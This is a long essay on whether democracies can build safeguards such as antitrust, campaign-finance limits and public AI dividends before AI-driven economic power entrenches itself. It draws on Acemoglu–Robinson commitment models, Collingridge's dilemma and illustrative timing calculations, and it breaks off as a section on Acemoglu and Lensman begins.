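# Can democratic safeguards be established before economic power from AI entrenches itself?

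## What the question asks and who disagrees about it

Artificial intelligence (AI) may shift income and control from people who work for a living to people who own computing hardware, data centres and the companies that train the most capable systems. These owners could spend some of their gains on politics and use the resulting influence to keep the rules in their favour. The question is whether democracies can set limits before these owners become powerful enough to block them. Economists, lawyers, AI researchers and company executives give very different answers.

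Machines and workers ordinarily make each other more productive, and the economic half of the worry is that AI could change this. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, illustrate the ordinary case with hammers: a surplus of hammers makes each hammer less useful and each pair of hands more valuable. For that reason, they think the economist Thomas Piketty was probably wrong about the past when he argued in 2013 that inequality keeps growing unless redistribution or some shock interrupts it. They expect his argument to hold in the future, because if AI and robots can do the work of the hands, a shortage of workers no longer limits the value of capital. The share of national income that goes to wages (the labour share) can then fall while the owners' share rises.

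A milder version does not depend on such a leap in technology. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, the economist Paul Krugman doubts that AI will cause mass unemployment. But data centres use a lot of capital and employ very few people, so when investment moves to them from housing and factories, demand for labour falls and wages grow more slowly. Krugman adds that a shift of income towards capital strengthens a small class of extremely wealthy owners in particular.

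The political half of the question is about leverage. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, since healthy and contented people produce more, pay more tax and rebel less. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, that reason would disappear. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their growing wealth to shape both policy and public opinion while this happens. Timcke (2025), in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding*, describes an auction in which the rich can outbid everyone else for influence over politicians and media, whatever their intentions. Piergiuseppe Fortunato, an economist at the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development, argues in Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common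 Enemy* (2026) that dominant firms of earlier industrial eras largely let public authorities write market rules, whereas the large technology platforms now help write them.

### The terms

Economic concentration means that a few people, firms or states hold a large and growing share of income, wealth, or control over production. It does not by itself amount to political control. Formal power is assigned by laws and constitutions, through votes and offices for example. Informal power comes from money, organisation, information or force, whether or not the law grants it. A billionaire and a nurse have equal formal power as voters because each has one vote, but only the billionaire can finance a national advertising campaign.

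Concentrated power is entrenched when its holders can block or undo attempts made through ordinary politics to limit it. The test is whether a majority that wants a limit can still get one by voting, legislating and going to court. Very rich people who lose such fights have influence, but their power is not entrenched.

A democratic safeguard is a rule or institution that is accountable to voters and that limits the concentration of economic power, limits its conversion into political power, or spreads the gains from AI. Requiring accountability to voters excludes a company's voluntary promise to behave well and a decree from an unelected council.

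Safeguards that limit the accumulation of economic power include antitrust law and wealth taxes. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues for antitrust and related tools on the ground that parts of the AI supply chain have one dominant supplier or only a few. Campaign-finance and disclosure laws instead restrict how money can be used in politics, or at least make the spending visible. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, propose public financing of campaigns and an end to the "revolving doors" through which people move between government and the industries it regulates. The remaining kind of safeguard widens ownership of the gains. For instance, a state can hold shares in a public investment fund and pay the returns to citizens as a dividend. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) assess such funds alongside windfall clauses, which are advance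 commitments by companies to share profits above some very high level.

These measures cannot replace one another. Antitrust can limit a fortune while it is forming but does little about one that already exists. A public dividend can make everyone richer without changing who controls the companies. 80,000 Hours considers a future in which most people live better than today's richest but have no say in anything important, which a dividend alone would not prevent.

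### What "in time" would mean

A safeguard is established in time if it becomes law, officials enforce it, and it can survive a challenge, all before its opponents gain the power to block it. Passing a law is a weak test on its own because a legislature can pass a tax and then leave the tax office understaffed. A regulator can also be captured, meaning controlled by the interests it exists to restrain.

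The safeguard lag is the time from the first serious proposal of a safeguard to its effective enforcement. If P is the year of the proposal, L the lag in years and E the year of entrenchment, the safeguard is in time when P + L < E. For example, a rule proposed in 2026 with a ten-year lag would be effectively enforced from 2036, so it would be in time only if entrenchment came after 2036.

Nobody can observe E in advance, and the guesses that bear on it vary widely. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, and a 50% chance that all human occupations would be automated by 2116. These are forecasts about automation, and entrenchment could come well before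 or well after it. Still, they suggest a range from less than one or two electoral terms to several generations. E also depends on the safeguards themselves, since an effective campaign-finance law would delay entrenchment.

Whether safeguards last matters as much as how soon they are established. 80,000 Hours warns that people in positions of authority might remove restraints that others had put in place, once those restraints became inconvenient. A law passed in 2026 would not count as an established safeguard if a captured legislature repealed it in 2032.

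### Warnings from the industry, and an unequal starting point

Some of the sharpest warnings come from people who stand to gain from AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei treated the concentration of economic power as a danger separate from job losses and inequality. He wrote that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole, and that without that leverage a small group could in effect control government policy. He worried that this was already starting to happen.

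Amodei compares today's fortunes with John D. Rockefeller's, which came to about 2% of US GDP in the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century. The same percentage today would be about $600 billion, and Amodei put Elon Musk's fortune at roughly $700 billion before most of AI's economic effect had arrived. (The ratio only gives a sense of scale, because a fortune is accumulated wealth and GDP is a year's output.) He then imagined AI, chip and related companies with revenue of about $3 trillion a year and a combined value of about $30 trillion, and personal fortunes well into the trillions.

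The political part of Amodei's account is more relevant to timing. Data centres already contribute a substantial part of US growth, which ties the government's interests to those of the technology companies. As a result, he argued, companies are reluctant to criticise the government, and the government is hostile to regulating AI. He said there is so much money in AI that even the simplest measures are hard to pass. His remedies for economic concentration are restraint by companies, a less partisan relationship between industry and government, progressive taxation and philanthropy, but not antitrust or limits on political spending. He argued that billionaires have a practical reason to support a well-designed tax, because they would otherwise get a bad one "designed by a mob".

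A month later Amodei told the podcast host Nikhil Kamath that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in his industry, which had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident". Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort...*, also reported that he insisted warning about risks is not in Anthropic's commercial interest. That claim deserves some scepticism because, by the essay's own account, Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it spoke up for regulation, so speaking up does not seem to have hurt it commercially. His remarks are testimony from someone with an unusually good view of the industry that the blocking of safeguards has begun, but other evidence is needed to show that it has.

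In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (July 2026), Krugman asks the reader to imagine AI arriving in the America of the 1950s or 1960s, with strongly progressive taxes, robust antitrust policy and low inequality. He thinks that country would very likely have contained the damage. In his view, AI has instead arrived in a country where wealth is far more concentrated than in the Gilded Age, and where that concentration is both a cause and an effect of low taxes on capital and weak enforcement. If he is right, it is too late, at least in the United States, to act before wealth becomes concentrated, but still possible to act before AI adds to that concentration. The comparison with the 1950s is a thought experiment that nobody can test directly. Krugman also allows that the harm from AI might itself provoke a pushback against oligarchy.

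### Five positions

The institutions-first view holds that safeguards must exist before economic power concentrates, because afterwards the powerful will block them. Bell and Korinek come close to this view. They fear that inequality and weakened democracy could reinforce each other, especially quickly after a shock such as mass displacement of workers, and they want governments to reduce inequality and strengthen democratic institutions together. Carvalho (2025) gives a starker reason to act early, arguing in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that once elites no longer depend on workers, they have an incentive to undo the progressive reforms of the twentieth century and no incentive to support a universal basic income. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very bad consequences. A weaker form of the view, which does not imply that late action is hopeless, has wide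 support. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence letter calling on leaders to build the institutions needed to steer AI (Associated Press, 2026).

Others hold that safeguards normally follow visible harm and can still work when they do. IPS Journal's *Enough is enough* takes this view of reversing concentrated wealth and power. It blames the growth of private fortunes largely on governments, which sold public assets and deregulated finance, and it reports on a Paris summit that discussed reversing the concentration through taxes on extreme wealth and democratic control of AI. Krugman's hope for a pushback also fits this view. Surprisingly, part of Carvalho's own history does too. He writes that the advanced economies built their welfare states to stave off the threat of socialist revolution, after industrialisation had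 already torn up the old order. The disagreement with the institutions-first camp is about whether people could still exert that kind of pressure. Strikes and uprisings frightened governments that needed workers and soldiers. 80,000 Hours argues that they would be ineffective if AI did the work and the fighting.

Another group thinks that hasty rules would make matters worse, though its members differ on who would gain too much power. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI is dangerous but objects to centralising access to it for the sake of safety, because a handful of private companies then decide who may work at the frontier. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, says that antitrust action could hurt the small firms it is meant to protect. Worstall, in *Would you prefer the money-crazed or the power-mad?*,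 considers the state the greater danger. He argues that private owners should have whatever power AI creates, because people who want money are eventually satisfied and people who want to rule others never are. His argument assumes that wealth and political power will stay separate, which Amodei and Fortunato doubt.

There is a more careful case for worrying about the state. 80,000 Hours, which wants action against concentration, concedes that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only a company leader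 add up to only about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see the threat and has the means to stop it. The author says the numbers are largely gut estimates, and they concern a far more extreme outcome than a blocked tax bill. But if the reasoning behind them is right, safeguards against heads of government need at least as much care as safeguards against companies.

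Others do not expect AI to concentrate power that far. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, answer scholars who compare AI to the railways. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several, and the comparison rests on the high cost of training a model, the low cost of using it, and a supposed loop in which more users yield more data and better models. On data, Goldstein and Salib reply that companies now compete to build the best virtual environments in which models learn by doing, rather than to collect the most training data. They also think that some market power encourages innovation, so breaking it up could raise prices and lower quality in the long run. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* adds that, several years into the boom, durable market power and demonstrable harm to competition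 are still hard to find.

Competition between AI companies does not settle the matter, because rival firms may share an interest in light regulation and low taxes and lobby for them together. Trammell and Patel's prediction is also about owners as a group against workers as a group, so it could come true with fifty AI companies as easily as with three. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates the assumptions behind that prediction: how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out, how far investment returns differ, and who ultimately pays a tax on capital.

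Finally, some think it is already too late. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) calls it "simply delusional" to expect today's democratic institutions to check the power that large technology companies are assembling, let alone the autonomous power of the AI they are developing. It argues that modern democratic states have always combined equal votes with unequal wealth, and that this inequality limits what the votes can do. On this reasoning, the problem is not only lateness, because a law passed in 2015 would have failed too. The welfare states of the last century are evidence against so general a claim, although governments built them while employers still needed workers.

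## Theoretical arguments that safeguards must come first

The view that institutions must come first is largely an explanation of why it mattered that welfare states were created while employers still needed workers. Writers who apply it to AI start from inequality, market power or public revenue, but they all rely on an older idea from political economy called the commitment problem. A promise to share wealth later is worth little if the people it was made to will be unable to enforce it.

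### Inequality and weak democracy

Bell and Korinek (2023) argue in *AI's Economic Peril* that rising inequality weakens democracy, and that a weakened democracy is less able to reduce inequality. If both claims are true, one rise in inequality leads to further rises, and a government that waits will face more inequality and be less able to reduce it. Bell and Korinek therefore conclude that policymakers must act swiftly.

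Bell and Korinek think democracy is damaged in several ways: rich people gain influence over policy, corruption spreads, and the rest of the public becomes discontented and more open to populism. They fear that a country could then settle into a new equilibrium with much wider income gaps and a weaker voice for ordinary citizens.

The stronger this feedback loop is, the stronger the case for early action. Suppose that each point added to an inequality index damages democracy enough to add another half-point later. An initial rise of 10 points leads to 5 more, then 2.5, and the total levels off at 20. If each point instead adds a full point or more, the rise never levels off by itself. With a half-point loop, late reform is harder but can still work. The feedback can also help reformers. Bell and Korinek expect policies that protect democratic processes to reduce inequality, which would further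 strengthen democracy.

An obvious reply is that people can still vote, and the more income goes to a small group, the larger the majority that would gain from taxing it. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, accepts that AI may widen the gap between everyone else and those who own capital or are highly skilled, and that social tension could destabilise democracies. But he thinks economic growth and democratic governments' capacity to respond may soften these effects.

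Bell and Korinek therefore need to explain why a majority would fail to use its votes. Elite influence could explain it, if money decides which policies the parties offer. Populism is a less certain explanation, because angry voters may elect either a government that taxes large fortunes or one that dismantles the courts.

### Market power over artificial labour

Carvalho starts with production. He thinks that the leading AI companies could control a large part of the world's "cognitive labor force", meaning the AI systems that do work people now do with their minds. His argument about market power runs as follows:

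1. Advanced AI will keep requiring very large investments and proprietary knowledge, so only a few companies will be able to supply it.
2. Businesses throughout the economy will come to depend on those companies for cognitive work.
3. The companies will turn this dependence into political power.
4. Competition policy therefore has to limit their control over the economy before their political interests harden.

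Carvalho expects governments to help AI companies entrench their economic power. Governments exempt AI projects from rules on land use, energy and data because they need growth and are competing with China. State backing also lowers the companies' cost of capital, which helps them buy up suppliers and customers. The remaining customers face what economists call a hold-up problem. A firm that has cut its workforce and rebuilt its operations around AI cannot easily go back, so its supplier can raise the price and take much of the gain. The supplier could also deny service to a firm it dislikes, or to a whole country, in the equivalent of a national strike.

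Taxation gives the companies further influence. If AI displaces workers, income-tax revenue falls just as more people need support. Carvalho thinks the government would then have to "strike a deal" with the AI sector over taxes on companies and capital, and that the sector would gain a large say in state spending. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few taxpayers has a strong reason not to offend them, so it can limit them more easily before it depends on their taxes.

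All this depends on the leading companies having a "moat", or protection from competitors. Carvalho thought a moat became less likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap and capable R1 model in January 2025. If anyone can build and run advanced AI at low cost, a supplier that raises its prices or denies service loses the customer. He still expects some concentration to remain. Profits could move to companies that sell applications built on AI models, much as Google and Amazon profited more from the internet than the firms that supplied its equipment. Governments could also create a moat by restricting advanced models on security grounds.

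### The end of dependence on workers

Carvalho also argues that once AI and robots replace workers, unrest no longer threatens production, so elites lose their reason to keep the reforms that workers once won through it. This argument would hold even with no moat. Police can also use AI to contain protest. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after unrest and that the purchases quelled it.

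He adds that the rich might become hard to tax. Today, a family that owns a car factory sells cars, buys food and hires cleaners, and pays tax at each step. If the factory instead made robots that grew the family's food and cleaned its house, there would be no market transactions to tax.

Carvalho presents the scenario as a tail risk. He accepts that AI may affect society much as earlier automation did, and that it may even bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. He explores a worst case because risk management has to allow for one. That is a good reason to prepare, but it does not show that later safeguards would fail in the more likely futures, in which companies still need staff and governments still need taxpayers.

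Carvalho wants policymakers to act while it is still uncertain who will win. People can agree on fair rules more easily behind a "veil of ignorance", before they know their own place in the society that the rules will govern. But Carvalho claims only that the veil is still partly in place, and the founders and large shareholders of leading AI companies can already guess whether they will be among the winners.

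Divisions among the wealthy are another reason safeguards might still be won later. A bank or carmaker that pays inflated prices for AI has reason to want its suppliers restrained, and it has its own lobbyists. Carvalho expects the AI sector to fight competition policy with lobbying and lawyers, and he says that citizens may have to rely on rivalry between elite factions, or on one sympathetic faction, to win. He also worries that AI could unite the interests of the elite. Elite rivalry is a better answer to his fear of market power than to his fear that the elite will stop depending on everyone else, because owners of every kind might prefer lower taxes to supporting people whom none of them employs.

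### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reach a similar conclusion in their online essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. Much like 80,000 Hours, they argue that governments that no longer need their citizens' taxes would stop investing in people, and they add that companies that no longer need staff would do the same. People without income would then lose the means to make demands. The name refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of states that rely on income from oil or minerals to neglect their citizens.

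Drago and Laine use schools to answer the common objection that some jobs will always go to humans. They agree that most parents will probably still want a human teacher. But a state pays for schools partly because educated people later pay more tax, and that return would vanish. They also think competition between states would discourage generosity, since a state that taxed its AI companies to fund a universal basic income might fall behind states that did not.

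One proposed sign that the curse has begun is a rising share of government revenue from taxes on AI companies. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If today's democracies moved towards relying on AI companies as Saudi Arabia relies on oil, their governments would depend much less on their citizens' work.

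The argument is weaker for democracies than for dictatorships. AI may remove a government's financial reason to look after people, but the government still has a political reason as long as voters can dismiss it. Drago and Laine accept much of this. They point to Norway, which had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and say democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. They therefore hold a version of the institutions-first view, in which the institutions must be in place when the new revenue arrives. They put little trust in welfare that an autocrat grants under threat of revolt, because the regime can return to repression later.

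They also concede that incentives do not settle everything, because cultures, governments and institutions have a lot of inertia, but they expect material incentives to shape societies over the long run. In one of their examples, bronze was scarce, so only a small class of warriors could use it, and they dominated everyone else. Iron later armed whole armies, and power spread more widely. Policymakers can learn little from such examples about when these changes will happen. If institutional inertia lasts for forty years, a government could establish many safeguards in that time.

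Some people reply that abundance will make sharing cheap. A basic income that would cost 20% of a country's output today would cost 2% if output grew tenfold and the payment stayed the same. Even mildly generous owners might agree to that. Drago and Laine accept that abundance would cushion people, but answer that neither greed nor competition has a natural stopping point, and that nobody should trust an arrangement in which they have no power. The abundance argument does seem to weaken their prediction that most people will become destitute, but it does much less to answer the fear that most people will lose any say in how they live.

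### Why a promise to share later is not enough

Owners of AI could promise today to share their gains tomorrow, but people might reasonably refuse to rely on that. An elite's promise of reform is often not credible, because the elite will later have an incentive to break it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) describes this problem in its background paper for the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, which Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson shared with Simon Johnson, partly for their work on it.

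Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, use the idea to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them. The elites could have kept control and paid the poor to stay calm, but Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the poor would not have believed the payments would continue.

Their model has a poor majority and a rich elite that initially holds all political power. In each period, the poor have a chance q of being able to mount a successful revolution, whatever happened in the period before. When a revolution is possible, the elite can buy peace with a payment or extend the vote. If it keeps power, it stops paying as soon as the danger passes. If it extends the vote, the poor majority sets taxes in every later period.

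To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the largest possible yearly payment is worth 1 to a poor family, which values each future year at 95% of the year before. A permanent vote then secures payments worth 20 in total. If revolution is possible in only one year out of ten, an elite that keeps power will pay 1 now and, on average, payments worth 1.9 over all later years, for a total of 2.9. If the family could gain 10 from a revolution, 2.9 will not satisfy it, and the elite has to extend the vote. But if revolution is possible in eight years out of ten, the expected payments are worth 16.2, and the elite can prevent a revolution without extending the vote.

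People with constant leverage can rely on a promise because they can punish anyone who breaks it, but people with temporary leverage need something that will outlast their leverage. Acemoglu and Robinson use this distinction to explain why Germany, with the strongest socialist party of its time, got a welfare state before it got real democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote. In a later paper, *Theory of Political Transitions*, they make the general point that because the threat of revolution is often temporary, redistribution now does not guarantee redistribution in the future.

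If AI replaces most workers, leverage that may now look lasting would prove temporary. Suppose that a strike can stop production in 2026 but not in 2040. A company's promise in 2026 to share its 2040 profits would then depend on its goodwill. Workers who foresaw this would ask for a lasting institution now, such as seats on the board or shares in a public fund, and would accept a smaller immediate payment to get it. This is the main theoretical reason to think that the order of events matters.

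In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite breaks its promise because payments are costly and it loses nothing by stopping them. If AI created such abundance that the payments became trivially cheap, the elite would be less tempted to stop. A little generosity or concern for reputation might then be enough to keep the payments going, but people would still have no remedy if the elite stopped paying.

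### Whether the institution itself would last

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that an elite cannot take the vote back once it has granted it. They argue that excluding people from politics becomes difficult once parties have formed, though they acknowledge that coups happen. Their own account includes an exception in France, which introduced universal male suffrage in 1849 and took the vote from 2.8 million men the following year, before Louis Napoleon seized power in 1851. Their paper on political transitions also mentions Latin American military coups aimed specifically at reducing redistribution.

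The assumption matters more for AI than it did for the nineteenth century. British elites who wanted to withdraw the vote in 1900 would have faced workers who could still strike and riot. If AI made strikes and riots harmless, institutions would lose that protection, as promises would. A legal right to a share of AI profits might be no more secure than a company's promise unless somebody still had the power to defend it. Courts, media and armed forces that answer to the law could provide some of that power, as long as they stayed independent.

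In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, what voters can gain is also limited because people can produce goods either in the market, where the state can tax them, or at home, where it cannot. If capital produces A in the market and B at home, owners will abandon the market when the tax rate rises above (A − B)/A. With A at 100 and B at 40, a democracy can tax up to 60%. If robots raised home production to 80, the limit would fall to 20%. Carvalho's family with its robot factory is an extreme case of this limit. Voters could keep full political rights and still have much less to tax.

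An elite might also refuse any concession and use force. *Democratization or Repression* considers an elite that may have to choose between repression and full democracy. If AI makes surveillance and policing cheaper, repression becomes more attractive, so workers who press their demands while they still have leverage could meet force instead of reform.

Other scholars have disputed parts of the model and its history. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) issued a correction, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) identifies the corrected passage as Proposition 1, which contains the cut-off between paying the poor and giving them the vote. The broad reasoning about credibility is therefore safer to use than the exact cut-off. Acemoglu and Robinson also cite statements by the prime minister, Earl Grey, as evidence that the threat of revolution drove Britain's Reform Act of 1832. Osborne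 (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misread those statements.

Elites may also have extended the vote for reasons of their own. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, reexamine why the British elite allowed democratisation when it held power, and Carvalho cites them on the role of competition within the elite. Acemoglu and Robinson agree that such competition probably contributed, as did changing values and pressure from the middle class, but they consider the threat of revolution the main factor in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. The disagreement matters for AI because, if rivalry between factions was enough to extend the vote, people without economic leverage might still gain safeguards whenever one group of owners needed their support against another.

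### How money can make up for lost votes

Even an institution that lasts may not change much. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) argue that when a country becomes more democratic, citizens gain formal power, but the elite can offset part or all of its loss by investing more in informal power, for instance through lobbying.

*Persistence and Dysfunctional Democracies*, a set of lecture slides (Acemoglu, 2019), gives a simple version of the argument. In it, M landowners hold equal parts of the land, L. They earn a higher rent per unit of land when the law represses labour than when workers are free to seek the best wage. If the difference is D, each landowner gains D × L/M from repression. Democracy makes repression harder to maintain, but landowners may still find it worth paying for the influence to keep it.

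Economic concentration can make it easier for owners to organise, which makes it riskier to count on divisions among them. For example, a tax might cost an industry $10 billion a year. If the industry consists of five equal companies, each would save $2 billion a year by blocking the tax, so each has a strong reason to pay for lobbying. If it consists of a thousand equal companies, each would save only $10 million and may leave the lobbying to others. Rivalry between AI suppliers and their corporate customers could still survive concentration, because their interests conflict.

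If the elite fully makes up for the formal power it loses under democracy, economic policy will be the same with democracy as without it. The timing of safeguards would then not matter, since an early one would fail just as a late one would. This is a problem for the view that safeguards must come first, which Acemoglu and Robinson's earlier model seems to support strongly.

In the 2006 working-paper version, Acemoglu and Robinson find that order matters again if democracy limits the use of informal power, or if economic institutions are costly to change. A country then switches between regimes over time, and its current institutions affect which regime is likely to come next, so a reform won early can have lasting effects. However, if political institutions are harder to change than economic ones, the result may be a "captured democracy", in which elections continue but economic rules favour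 the elite. They draw examples from the US South, Latin America and Liberia.

This suggests giving early priority to safeguards that protect the others. Companies that dislike an AI regulator, for example, can lobby to cut its staff without changing its legal powers. Limits on political spending and on the revolving door between government and industry would make that harder, although owners could still look for other ways to buy influence.

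### A race between growth and delay

A simple calculation shows what coming first would require. Take a group that holds 5% of a country's wealth, and let its wealth grow faster than everyone else's by a continuous rate of g a year. At the start, it has 5 units of wealth for every 95 that others hold. To reach a 25% share, it needs 25 for every 75. The ratio between its wealth and everyone else's has to grow by a factor of 6.33, which takes:

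years to reach 25% = ln(6.33) / g

At g = 0.2, this takes about 9.2 years. At g = 0.6, it takes about 3.1. (A continuous rate of 0.2 means that the ratio grows by 22% each year, and a rate of 0.6 means 82%.)

Suppose that entrenchment happens at 25%, and that a safeguard lawmakers propose at the outset takes 5.3 years to take effect. That is roughly the time from the proposal of the European Union's AI Act in April 2021 to August 2026, when most of its obligations were originally due to apply. The safeguard arrives in time only if g is below about 0.35.

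The 25% threshold is an assumption. Carvalho writes of a "point of no return" without saying where it lies, and nothing in the models above yields a figure for it. Changing the threshold changes the answer a good deal:

| | Threshold of 15% | Threshold of 25% | Threshold of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years to threshold at g = 0.2 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 14.7 |
| Years to threshold at g = 0.35 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 8.4 |
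| Years to threshold at g = 0.6 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Highest g at which a 5.3-year lag is short enough | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.56 |

If lawmakers wait two years before proposing the safeguard, it takes 7.3 years in total, and the highest tolerable g for the 25% threshold falls from 0.35 to 0.25. Cutting the original lag by two years would raise the highest tolerable g from 0.35 to 0.56.

Fast economic growth does not by itself mean a high g. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes a Silicon Valley vision in which AI raises growth to 20% to 30% a year. If everyone's wealth grew at 30%, g would be zero and the group's share would stay at 5%. Such growth could still strain institutions by changing the economy faster than legislators can respond, but the calculation does not include this effect.

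It also treats the group as united and keeps g constant. A forum post, *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* (not peer-reviewed), describes a more elaborate model in which AI companies gain power while society reacts against them. The model's key parameter is how far a lead in AI research compounds. A compounding lead would raise g over time, and a strong public reaction could lower it before the companies reached any threshold.

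The calculation also assumes that a safeguard works once officials enforce it. If owners can fully offset it by spending more on influence, as they sometimes can in Acemoglu and Robinson's 2008 model, the safeguard will not constrain them, no matter how slowly their wealth grows.

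## Theoretical arguments against acting early

Even a safeguard that owners cannot offset may do harm if lawmakers write it before they understand the problem. In the race between growth and delay, every safeguard that arrives in time counts as a success, even a bad one. Many critics of the institutions-first view think early rules are especially likely to be bad.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge argued that society can easily change a technology's course while it is young, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, people and firms have come to depend on the technology, and control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

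Only half of the dilemma supports waiting, although people often cite it as a reason to wait. The other half, that technologies become hard to change, is close to the institutions-first view. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge wanted decisions that society could correct quickly and cheaply, several technical options instead of one, and continued scrutiny of technologies that were already established. He did not recommend waiting. A law can meet his standard if, for example, it includes an expiry date (a sunset clause) or takes effect only past a measured threshold (a trigger rule).

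His standard also applies to the technology. Collingridge distrusted projects with long lead times, very large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle. Large AI data centres share several of these features. A government that subsidises them heavily, like one that passes a rigid law, is making a commitment it may find hard to reverse.

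The dilemma is also less severe for some risks than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that a new technology often does harm in familiar ways. A new factory process may be poorly understood, while the pollutants it emits are well understood. Similarly, AI wealth can influence politics through lobbying and campaign spending, old methods that lawmakers can study without knowing what AI will be able to do in 2035. However, the article also lists AI among the technologies that are too loosely defined to regulate neatly, and it finds risks harder to manage when they depend on how people and governments respond. Lawmakers will therefore probably know enough to write a disclosure law before they know enough to write rules for AI models.

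The same article gives some support to the view that late safeguards will work. In pollution control, advocates often lose the first round or two, then win as the damage grows and the remedies get cheaper. Rich countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before cleaning them up. But the article counts this as a success only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible damage in the meantime. For economic power, the equivalent condition is that owners do not become entrenched before the public wins.

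### The value of waiting for information

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher formalized this trade-off in 1974, in work on the irreversible development of natural land. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives.

Suppose a government can limit economic concentration in year one or wait until year two. The limit reduces output by 10 each year it is in force. There is a 30% chance that concentration is harmful, and if it is, it will do 100 in damage in year two unless a limit is in force. By year two, everyone knows whether concentration is harmful.

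If concentration is reversible, a limit works as well in year two as in year one. Waiting costs 3 on average, because there is a 30% chance that concentration turns out to be harmful and the government pays 10 for a limit in year two. Acting at once costs 13 on average, 10 more than waiting, because the government also pays for the limit in year one. It repeals the limit in year two if concentration turns out to be harmless.

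If concentration is irreversible, owners can block any new limit by year two, so a government that waits gets the same information but can no longer use it. Waiting then has an expected loss of 30 (a 30% chance of damage worth 100). Acting at once still has an expected loss of 13, so it is better by 17.

Irreversible safeguards change the result again. If nobody can repeal the early limit, it costs 20 whether or not concentration is harmful:

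| Average cost of each choice | Late limit always works | Owners always block a late limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 30 |
| Act now, with a limit that can be repealed | 13 | 13 |
| Act now, with a permanent limit | 20 | 20 |

The difference between 13 and 20 is the option value of repeal. It matters most when harm is fairly unlikely. If the chance of harm is 15% and concentration is irreversible, the expected loss is 15 from waiting, 11.5 from a repealable limit and 20 from a permanent one. The government should then act early, but only if it can repeal the limit later.

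Real cases probably lie between the two columns. At a 30% chance of harm, a repealable early limit is better than waiting if owners have more than about a 37% chance of blocking a later one. For a permanent early limit, the threshold is about 63%.

Some safeguards are hard to undo. A government could try to spread control over AI by making companies publish their most capable models, but it could not recall the copies if the models proved dangerous. *Robust Technology Regulation (2024)* treats research and development in general as irreversible, because people who have learned how to build a bomb will always know how. But if a safeguard is easy to repeal, a captured government can repeal it as easily as a well-informed one can.

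Spending on the capacity to regulate may avoid some of this conflict. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, accept that governments may lock in poor rules if they act too early and lose their chance if they act too late. They argue for building governance capacity now, whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about AI. Suppose owners in the example above have a 50% chance of blocking a late limit, so waiting costs 16.5. If spending 2 on expert staff and legal powers cut that chance to 20%, preparing and then waiting would cost 10.4 in total, less than either acting at once or waiting without preparing. These figures are invented, and owners might use the intervening year to weaken the regulator.

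The example also assumes that everyone accepts the new information. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives two reasons to doubt this. It cites Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argue that countries overfish partly because political pressure leads officials to resolve scientific uncertainty in favour of bigger catches. It also notes that scientists had established the importance of greenhouse gases two or three decades before climate change reached the policy agenda, and that interests opposed to controls then kept up an appearance of scientific dispute. Companies that grow rich from AI could similarly pay for research that finds their power harmless. Waiting would still produce evidence, but voters might find that evidence harder to judge.

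### Acemoglu and Lensman's model of gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to AI. They ask how fast a society should adopt a technology that raises growth but might turn out to be dangerous.

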